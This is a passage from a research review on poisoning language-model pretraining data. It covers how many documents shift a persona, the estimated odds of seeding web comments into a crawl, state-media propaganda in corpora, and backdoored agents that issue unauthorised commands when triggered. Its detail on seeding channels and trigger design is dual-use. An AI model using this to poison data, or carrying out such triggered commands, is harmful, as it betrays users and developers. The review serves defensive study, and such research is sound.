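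The examples also differ in who is speaking. In fine-tuning, the bad code is the assistant's own answer, so the model learns directly what the assistant does. A web page about a dishonest AI is written by someone else, so it affects the model only if the model connects that AI with the character it later plays.

Counting examples can hide large differences in how many relevant tokens a model learns from. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compared documents with question-and-answer pairs containing similar material about compassion for animals. The documents provided 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the question-and-answer pairs. The pairs provided only about 190,000 because the model was trained on just the answers.

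So a count from fine-tuning could be far too low for pretraining. It could conceivably be too high instead, since a base model doesn't yet have an assistant character for the poison to displace.

### Is a persona cheap or expensive to shift?

The argument that a few documents can change a model's persona starts from the idea that the model already contains the new one. According to the persona selection model, a theory that Minder and colleagues build on, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, an attacker only has to influence which character is selected.

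Some direct evidence supports the first half of this. Researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, and can strengthen a trait by adding more of its direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the directions for four traits existed within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens, and still worked after post-training. The bird names also support it, because a model can't learn what the 19th century was like from 208 names, so GPT-4.1 must have learned that earlier.

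But it may still take many web pages to select a character that the model already has available. All the very small counts come from training on the assistant's own answers, which is where the selection happens. The theory could therefore be entirely right even if a few hundred web pages have no effect.

Those who expect a change of persona to take many documents make two arguments, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that the corpus already contains a great deal of text about AI. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, about 46 billion tokens, though it probably caught a lot of text that has little to do with how an AI behaves. Their added documents came to about a ninth of the flagged text, and the ones showing well-behaved AI still cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The added documents clearly didn't need to outweigh all the competing text,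 most of which presumably has no bearing on what an AI would do in a dilemma.

The evidence better supports the other argument, that post-training trains the persona directly. In Tice and colleagues' models, the late documents about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by 29 points in the base model but by only 6 or 7 after post-training. In OpenAI's models, the difference had mostly disappeared in conversations and agent tasks. Developers are also getting better at this kind of training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios improved it across dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover.

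Shifting a model's persona looks easy for anyone who can write its post-training data and hard for anyone who can only publish web pages. The second claim is less certain, because Tice and colleagues, Minder and colleagues and OpenAI all used hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and none tested whether a few hundred documents would be enough.

### Pretraining as preparation

A third view is that pretraining text mainly reduces the amount of later data an attacker needs. Suppose someone wants a model that secretly serves a particular company. Web pages alone might only teach the model who runs the company, what they want and how a loyal agent would act. The attacker could then use fewer and more innocent-looking post-training examples, because these would only have to point to something the model had already learned. The attacker would still need a way to get those examples into the post-training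 data.

Earlier text does affect what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first trained on different documents about intended behaviour. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of their written values. Models that had trained on the comments from the start still cited the missing article, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while ordinary models never did. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that changing the default persona in one round of fine-tuning made the effects of a later round, under other instructions, spread more widely.

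*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this is. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one of the two policies, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions on which both policies agreed.

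When the policies later disagreed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the price documents chose the lowest price 92% of the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the documents determined what each model learned from it, as the preparation argument predicts.

Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The charter model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the price model chose the lowest price in 46%. The 164 examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, less than 0.05% of the midtraining tokens. In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only talked to it would probably have missed the change.

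The preparation therefore works as long as later training does not settle which behaviour the model should adopt. A developer whose post-training includes a few examples of the right behaviour could undo the effect of an expensive campaign without knowing about it. An attacker who can insert 164 examples may not need the campaign. However, the experiment tested a choice between two policies in an invented trade, and a general character might be harder to override.

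Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer post-training examples an attacker needs after placing documents in pretraining. Baines and colleagues came closest, by varying both the amount of midtraining text and the number of one-sided fine-tuning examples. Small changes in the examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of text.

### Count and corpus size

No published pretraining study has varied the number of persona documents and the size of the corpus independently. Tice and colleagues used a single corpus size, apart from the extra billion tokens at the end, and list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough. Minder and colleagues trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, but they also changed the model size and inserted comments into about the same share of documents, so the number of comments grew with the corpus. Baines and colleagues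 varied the amount of midtraining documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens but always added an equal amount of ordinary text, so the documents stayed at half of the mix.

Only fine-tuning experiments have separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* kept the number of obsolete bird names at 600 while increasing the clean data to 20,000 examples, and the persona became stronger. When the total was fixed at 5,000 examples, the persona was strongest at intermediate poisoned fractions, as were the German answers in the same study. These results come from two small models and a persona tied to one name.

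## July 2026: from documents published to documents trained on

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the training data, but someone who can only publish on the web can't do that. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability $p$ for text in public comments at about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a corpus would take around 190,000 attempts.

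### The HalfLife estimate

Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it:

$$p = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

To estimate the chance that a page accepts outside text, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.

They did the rest on saved copies of pages, because posting on live sites could have harmed the sites or their readers. They replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers, then ran the program that the Olmo 3 developers used to extract plain text from a page's code. The program removes menus and other clutter, along with some comments, but 71.9% of the inserted comments survived. Separately, they posted comments to test websites on their own computers and confirmed that the text appeared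 where a crawler would read it.

The pages then went through the filters for Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus. A set of rules removes blocked addresses, very short pages, and pages with odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. Only 28.8% of the pages passed. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, requiring a classifier to rate the page as more than 65% likely to be English. A quality classifier, with a different threshold for each topic, kept 47.1% of what remained. Together the filters let through about 5.5%, so

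$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The filters apply to whole pages, and an inserted comment is only a small part of one, so whether a page passed depended mostly on what other people had written there. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with inserted comments. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly. Careful wording therefore helps a seeder little. The filters also don't check whether comments are true, and one that passed claimed that there is no gravity in Australia.

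Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the two percentages have different denominators, since 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled and 0.067% is a share of the pages kept. Developers keep only a small part of a crawl, so pages with comments could make up much more than 0.13% of the corpus.

The estimate overstates a seeder's chances for several reasons. It treats every page with comments as open to anyone, but in a separate survey in the paper, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, let people post without an account. At that share, $p$ would fall to about 0.03%, and placing 250 documents would take roughly 850,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would lower $p$ further. The sample also contained only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and the next crawl might skip a page or reach it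 before the comment appears.

Removing duplicates made no difference in this test, but a small sample from a single crawl has few duplicates to remove. In the full Olmo 3 pipeline, deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that had passed the first filters. A developer with other filters would have a different $p$.

### How many attempts

Getting $n$ poisoned documents into the training data takes $n/p$ attempts on average. The smallest amount in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 documents, would therefore take 1.9 million pages, and 50,000 documents would take 38 million.

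The 190,000 pages needed for 250 documents are a random sample of the crawl, including pages with no comments. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect, so a random sample is a neutral starting point, and it lets them compare comments with other ways of placing text. But a program can skip the roughly 97% of pages that have no comments with almost no effort. The actual work is closer to the number of pages with comments, which is about 6,500 for 250 documents and about 1.3 million for 50,000.

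Much of the remaining loss comes from the language filter, which rejects pages that aren't in English. That filter isn't a defence against poisoning either, and a developer who wants a multilingual model would keep many of the pages it rejects.

The formula gives an average. If every page were an independent draw, a seeder aiming for 250 documents would usually end up within about 30 of that. In practice, a single decision by the developer, such as dropping all comments, could remove every seeded document.

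### What a defender gains

Graf and colleagues don't calculate the effect of further defences, but their formula extends to them easily. Suppose a new filter removes a share $q$ of the poisoned documents that would otherwise get through, and the developer trains on a randomly chosen share $s$ of the crawl. The attempts needed become

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{n}{p\,(1-q)\,s}$$

The first row of the table follows from their estimate. The other rows are arithmetic with this extended formula, not results from the paper.

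| Extra defence | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | 1.9 million | 38 million |
| A filter that removes half | 380,000 | 3.8 million | 77 million |
| A filter that removes 90%, or training on a tenth of the crawl | 1.9 million | 19 million | 380 million |
| Both of these, or a filter that removes 99% | 19 million | 190 million | 3.8 billion |

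A filter that catches half of the poison doubles the number of documents a seeder must publish, while improving a filter from 90% to 99% multiplies that number by ten. So a developer gains far more from catching nearly everything in one channel than from catching half of everything. The bottom right figure is more pages than a monthly Common Crawl release contains. Each release has roughly 2 billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council.

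Graf and colleagues suggest three filters. Developers could remove comments before training or screen them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag those with new comments. Removing all comments would bring $q$ close to 1 for this channel, but it would also discard everything useful that people write in them.

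Training on a random tenth of the crawl is a much worse tradeoff, because it discards nine tenths of the clean text along with the poison and leaves the poison rate the same. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents in the training set, the attacker must publish ten times as many, but if it needs a fixed share, discarding the data doesn't make the attack any harder.

### When a larger corpus helps the seeder

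The same reasoning in reverse means a larger corpus can make poisoning easier, depending on where the extra text comes from. The table applies to a seeder who has already placed the text and does nothing more.

| Change by the developer | Poisoned documents in the corpus | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the whole crawl instead of a tenth | Ten times as many | Same |
| Adding an equal amount of text from sources the seeder can't reach | Same | Half |
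| Adding a second crawl of the same pages and keeping duplicates | Two copies of each | Same |
| Adding a second crawl of the same pages and removing duplicates | Same | Same |
| Training on the whole corpus twice | Same, but the model trains on each one twice | Same |

If the count hypothesis holds, only the first change clearly helps the seeder. Adding books, licensed archives or crawls from before the seeding has no effect, though it would weaken the poison if the share mattered. Experiments that add clean text to a fixed set of poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues did, correspond to the second row. They can't show what happens when a developer collects more pages from a web that somebody has already seeded.

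Duplicates are common in real corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. State media here means news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates only within each crawl. Removing them across crawls would have left 58 million articles, so the average article appeared about twice. A seeded page that stays online could be duplicated in the same way. Comparing whole documents wouldn't catch one comment posted under a thousand different articles, because the pages around it differ.

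It is less clear whether a second copy of a document, or a second training pass over it, has as much effect as a second document. In Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning, that depended on how plausible the claim was. If repetition worked as well as new documents, training on everything twice would halve the number of attempts needed.

### Advertisements don't get in

Advertisers can also pay to place text on other people's pages on a large scale, so Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on advertisements that automated networks sell and deliver. They examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

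Running scripts during the crawl made little difference. Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in full, and three quarters of the ad slots filled with content from another site in a sealed frame, which text extraction doesn't reach. About 5.6% contained readable text, but the researchers found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code in it. With $p$ at or near zero, buying more advertisements doesn't help an attacker. The analysis excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that site owners place directly.

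A similar technical accident has limited a real campaign. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for Glassbridge, a group of websites run by Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. The sites load their articles through scripts, and every archived page DFRLab checked was missing the article text. Paid press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had evidently been trained on the text of one about a Chinese documentary, since it could complete the release almost word for word.

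### Rewriting removes gibberish and keeps beliefs

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four attacks Zhang and colleagues had tried. For each attack, they took 257 to 310 poisoned pages that had already passed the filters, split them into paragraphs, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in Wikipedia's style. The last column of the table applies the survival rates to the 190,000 attempts.

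| Attack | What had to survive | Survival | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% | 16 million |
| Repeating the prompt | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% | 19 million |
| Complying with harmful requests | Trigger | 6.7% | 2.9 million |
| Changing beliefs | The claim | 65.3% | 290,000 |

A paraphrase is supposed to keep a text's meaning and improve its form. A trigger or a run of random characters has no meaning to keep, so the rewriting model treats it as noise, but it should preserve a claim that one car maker is better than another. Both effects appeared in the attack that used harmful requests. The content of the requests survived 70% of the time, but the trigger usually disappeared, which left unpleasant text with no backdoor.

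Rewriting could therefore make a gibberish backdoor take more attempts to plant than a belief. In experiments where the text is already in the training data, the backdoor needs fewer documents, about 250 compared with the 2,000 to 10,000 that Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a belief in fine-tuning. Without rewriting, getting that many documents into the training data takes 190,000 attempts for the backdoor and 1.5 to 7.7 million for the belief. With rewriting, the backdoor takes 16 million attempts and the belief 2.4 to 12 million.

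The exact figures are not very reliable. Only three gibberish documents survived, so the true rate could easily be twice or half as high, and counts from fine-tuning may not hold in pretraining. The reversal also requires the developer to rewrite everything, because if the original pages stay in the corpus beside the paraphrases, the gibberish stays too.

Still, the survival rates differ by a factor of more than fifty. This suggests that ordinary data cleaning could nearly eliminate the attack researchers have studied most, but removes only a modest share of the documents in the attack a propagandist would want.

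### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, already publishes on this scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies from Russian state media and influencers and produces no articles of its own. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, counts at least 3 million articles a year and thinks they are probably flooding the training data of language models.

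The totals vary by source. Meduza (2025) reports 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone, citing an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counts more than 3.7 million altogether, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counts more than 5.8 million since 2014.

A year's output of 3.6 million is more than the 1.9 million attempts it would take to get 2,500 poisoned comments into a corpus, and about a tenth of the attempts needed for 50,000. But the network's odds are different, partly because it owns its pages and doesn't have to find one that accepts its text. It does have to attract crawlers to any new website, whereas a comment can go on a page they already visit.

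In November 2024, Common Crawl contained only 37 pages from the network's English-language site, DFRLab found. A year later it contained roughly 40,000. About one in eighty pages in the Olmo 3 pipeline reached the final mix, and at that rate about 500 of the 40,000 would end up in training. If all 40,000 were distinct and in English, and passed the remaining filters as often as the pages in the HalfLife test, the number would be about 5,400.

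Both figures are above 250, a number that accounts of the network often cite as a warning. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, describes 250 documents as enough to get information into a model of any size. But the experiment behind that number implanted gibberish rather than information, and the network's articles compete with a lot of other text about the war in Ukraine. They also cover thousands of subjects, so only a few of those 500 or 5,400 pages might support any particular claim.

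A developer can remove the network's own sites completely. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers did this using lists of sanctioned and unreliable domains. As far as they know, theirs was the first such filter for Russian state propaganda in language-model training. In the defender's formula, $q$ is then 1 for those addresses and 0 for copies of the same articles elsewhere.

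Leaked papers from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU sanctions, describe a plan that depends less on volume. The company was building a German imitation of Wikipedia with more than 200,000 pages, partly to train AI platforms, according to Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*. It planned to alter only some of the pages by hand, about 500 a month in that account and at least 100 in Fakty's *Росія намагалася маніпулювати відповідями ШІ* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. At those rates, it would alter between 1,200 and 6,000 articles a year, before any filtering. The papers are not evidence that the plan worked, and training was mixed with an older aim, ranking high in search results.

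### Live search and training are separate routes

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false article can reach a user within hours of publication without being in the training data. One page may be enough if the search ranks it highly, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor the size of the training corpus matters. This is also simpler to fix, because a company can block a website from its search results the same day, whereas removing the influence of text a model has already trained on may require new training.

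Most of the evidence about the Pravda network concerns answers from finished chatbots, which could come from either route. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in 33% of their responses. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to training data, but NewsGuard's audit didn't separate the two routes.

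Training on the network's pages probably doesn't explain most of that 33%. Common Crawl held 37 English pages from the network four months before the audit, and developers usually finish collecting data well before they release a model. Developers also have their own crawlers, so this isn't conclusive. The models could also have learned the same claims from the state media that the network copies.

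According to ISD, popular chatbots rarely cite the network. Centrum.cz reports that when the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, they named the network as a source for only two. These results are compatible with NewsGuard's, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the website that spread it.

The evidence for live search is more direct. In a July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos, five models gave 3,000 answers about claims from another Russian outlet, and about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral using the outlet's article as its source. Li and colleagues tested the mechanism in a controlled setting by giving models state media articles about territorial disputes. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they were given,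 most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

### Evidence of effects through training

DFRLab looked for traces of propaganda in a model itself by giving the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, without live search, the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it could continue them. The model reproduced a January 2023 article about Ukrainian laboratories from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

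DFRLab takes the second result as a sign that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee being in the training data. That is true, but the test can't confirm it here, because models seldom memorise text they have trained on only once or twice. Seventeen copies of one article are much easier to detect than thousands of articles with one copy each. A model can also recite an article without presenting its claims as true. The test can't assess the Pravda network, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023.

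Much stronger evidence comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. In that part of the corpus, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. If competing text on the same subject limits how far documents can shift a model's beliefs, the relevant figure is the share among these political documents.

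Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies on other people's pages, which a domain blocklist like TildeOpen's would miss.

Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on these articles and gave it ordinary English post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted news on the same events and random Chinese web pages had weaker effects, so part of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

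The figure of 6,400 is in the same range as the counts for single false facts. It has the same limitation, because the articles came near the end of training. The model had also seen little Chinese before then.

For commercial models the evidence is indirect. Several models completed distinctive phrases from state media between 3% and 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports considerably higher rates for newer models. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these findings has other possible explanations, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

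The balance can also change without anyone publishing more. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Part of the rise came from growth in controlled media around 2016, but the sharp increase after 2024 came from independent public broadcasters blocking web crawlers. Their pages fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. In languages with so little other text, a government may need few additional documents to supply most of a model's training text on a subject.

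## October 2026: how many documents leave an effect after post-training

The count of 250 documents describes base models, and the pretraining backdoor that Souly and colleagues put through simulated safety training didn't survive it. But people use finished assistants and agents, so they need to know how many poisoned documents still have an effect after post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, gives counts for an agent, a model that acts on a computer as well as writing text. In every configuration they tried, 250 documents had no detectable effect. About 500,000 had a large effect in the biggest model, but only with one of two triggers.

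### From a poisoned corpus to an agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, judging by the runs that report both a count and a rate, so 0.1% is around 500,000 documents. The poison was meant to make the finished agent issue an unauthorised command whenever a trigger appeared in its input.

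All of the post-training data was clean. It consisted of about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks that a program could check. Post-training produced a command-line agent that takes a user's description of a task and writes a command for the computer to run.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger is a string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so an attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The common trigger is a family of ordinary-looking strings that can appear in a user's request without the attacker's involvement. Strings from this family that never appeared in the poisoned data set off the behaviour as often as those that did.

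### One success in 32 tries

Hu and colleagues had the agent answer each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the unauthorised command. They argue that this suits the threat because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also report the single-try rate, the share of all answers that contained the command, which is closer to the risk in any one task.

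The table gives both measures at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, followed by the lowest and highest results.

| Parameters | Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | Common | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | Common | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
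| 4 billion | Common | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| 600 million | Rare | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0–0.2%) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0–1.1%) |
| 4 billion | Rare | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The successes must have clustered in a minority of requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk on each try, 32 tries would have produced at least one success for about 44% of requests, but the actual figure was 10.5%. In those requests, the agent wrote the command about one time in six. An attacker whose trigger appeared in 32 different tasks would therefore have a chance of at least one success nearer 44% than 10.5%.

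The common trigger worked much better than the rare one, but the test requests differed as well. The common trigger appeared in requests where a command of this kind could plausibly belong, while the rare trigger was attached to unrelated tasks, so the agent had to depart from what the user had asked for. The result seems to contradict the competing-text argument, which implies that a string found nowhere else should be the easiest to exploit, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the trigger itself.

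The same tests on the base models would have missed most of the problem, because the backdoor became visible during fine-tuning on clean data. With the rare trigger, the backdoor worked in the 4-billion-parameter models on an average of 0.4% of requests after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low first figure to the base models not having learned the chat format yet. Preference training then made almost no difference, and reinforcement learning lowered the figure to 10.5%. With the common trigger, the three base models ranged from 1.3% to 85%, but all of them ended up above 87%.

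Ordinary tests wouldn't have caught the poisoning either. The poisoned base models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on average across standard benchmarks. After post-training, the poisoned agents wrote the unauthorised command in at most 0.06% of their answers to requests without a trigger.

### Larger models were easier to poison

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so differences in dilution can't explain why the larger models were more vulnerable. With the common trigger, even the least affected 4-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the most affected 1.7-billion-parameter one. With the rare trigger, average vulnerability also rose with size, but the ranges overlapped. Backdoors also lasted best in the largest models in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

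Graf and colleagues found the opposite size trend for preferences between companies, which faded most in their larger models after fine-tuning. The two groups implanted very different things, a preference and a triggered command, and used different post-training, but neither study shows which difference matters.

Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but their main comparison holds the corpus at 100 billion tokens, while commercial developers train larger models on far more text. Even if 500,000 documents were still enough, getting them into the training data would take about 385 million attempts at the inclusion probability Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments.

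### What smaller doses did

A second set of runs used far fewer documents. Most of these runs gave each model its own corpus of about 25 tokens per parameter, a little above the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The table combines them with the low-dose runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, and its last row repeats one of the main runs for comparison. Every row is a single training run. The two columns headed "at least one success" refer to 32 tries.

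| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Corpus in tokens | Poison rate | Trigger | At least one success, after fine-tuning | At least one success, after all post-training | Single try, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.0003% | Rare | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.0003% | Common | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | Rare | 0% | 0% | 0% |
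| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | Common | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.00005% | Common | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.003% | Rare | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 2,500 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.003% | Common | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Common | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | Rare | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
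| 50,000 | 600 million | 15 billion | 0.07% | Rare | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | Rare | 30.1% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | Rare | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | Rare | 22.5% | 20.0% | 3.96% |

With 250 documents, all five models had zero successes after supervised fine-tuning, so the later stages could not lower the rate further. For a model with zero successes in 1,000 requests, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The researchers didn't test 250 documents with the rare trigger in the largest model, the combination in which 2,500 documents had the most effect.

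This is consistent with the experiment in which 250 documents implanted gibberish, because those documents were about eight times as long. But length can't explain the whole difference. The 2,500 shorter documents succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests, even though they contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that implanted gibberish at every model size. A more complex behaviour therefore probably needs more data, although some of the difference may come from post-training.

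*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* emphasizes in its abstract that the attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.0005%. The evidence is one model, which wrote the command at least once for about 14 requests in 1,000, and in roughly 22 of 32,000 answers overall. The effect is probably real, because the model never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, and the unpoisoned models never wrote it at all. But the effect is very small, and nobody knows whether a second training run would show it.

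### Count or share?

With 50,000 documents in each of the three corpora, the result rose from 0.6% in the smallest model to 20.8% in the middle one, then fell to 0.8% in the largest. The number of documents alone doesn't explain this, because the results should then have been about equal, or have risen with model size if larger models also learn more from each document. The poison rate alone doesn't explain it either, because the smallest model had the highest rate and the lowest result.

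The advantage of size and the fall in the poison rate could together explain the three results. The advantage of size might outweigh the fall in the poison rate between the smallest and middle models, and the reverse might be true between the middle and largest. That would favour the share hypothesis, but two opposing effects of unknown strength can fit almost any three numbers.

Chance could also produce the whole pattern. At 0.1%, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the rare trigger differed only in their random seeds, yet their results ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. That is a factor of about 30, larger than the factor of 26 between 20.8% and 0.8%. At the largest model size, 2,500 documents gave a slightly higher result than 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to using one seed per setting. The same two models ranked in the same order when the researchers moved the trigger to another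 position in the requests, with 1.7% for 2,500 documents and 0.4% for 50,000. The unexpected order therefore seems to come from the training runs and not from the choice of test.

The results are even harder to explain when comparing models of the same size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens. With about 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens, three models of that size averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. Neither hypothesis predicts this, because the run with the higher score had a tenth of the documents and a quarter of the poison rate. Perhaps the longer training on clean text made the models more resistant, or perhaps the single run's high score was due to chance. The smallest models don't show the same reversal. They scored 0.6% with 50,000 documents in 15 billion tokens and averaged 2.1% with ten times as many documents in 100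 billion.

The runs on a fixed corpus of 100 billion tokens can't distinguish between the hypotheses. They do show a large increase for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.8% with 50,000 documents to 20.0% with 500,000, but another random seed at the higher count gave only 3.8%.

A proper test would put the same 50,000 documents into corpora of, say, 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens, keep the model at 1.7 billion parameters, and repeat each run several times. Hu and colleagues took 3.7 days to pretrain a model of this size on 100 billion tokens with eight processors. Five runs at each corpus size would take about 26 days on the same machine, plus the post-training. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but five runs might still be too few if the results vary as much as they did at 0.1%.

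### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All the figures so far come from documents that state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrate the behaviour by showing an assistant responding to the trigger with the command. They took this approach from Zhang and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were sample chats.

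At 0.1%, the demonstrations did far worse than the stated rules. In the largest model, the common trigger succeeded on 3.2% of requests after demonstrations and 92.7% after stated rules. The single-try rates were 0.1% and 50.9%, respectively. With the rare trigger, the demonstrations had almost no effect at any model size.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, while statements teach something closer to a belief. Clean post-training contains many examples of how an assistant should respond, and these can overwrite a pattern learned earlier. It contains nothing about the stated rule, so it does not overwrite it. The agent can apply the rule in a chat format that the poisoned documents never used.

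Their measurements support only part of this. The models trained on demonstrations scored close to zero at every stage, including before post-training, so there is no sign that post-training erased a working backdoor. The models may have learned the behaviour only in the chat formats of the poisoned documents and not in the new one. Testing the base models in one of the original formats would show whether they had. The two sets of documents also differed in variety, which may have contributed to the gap.

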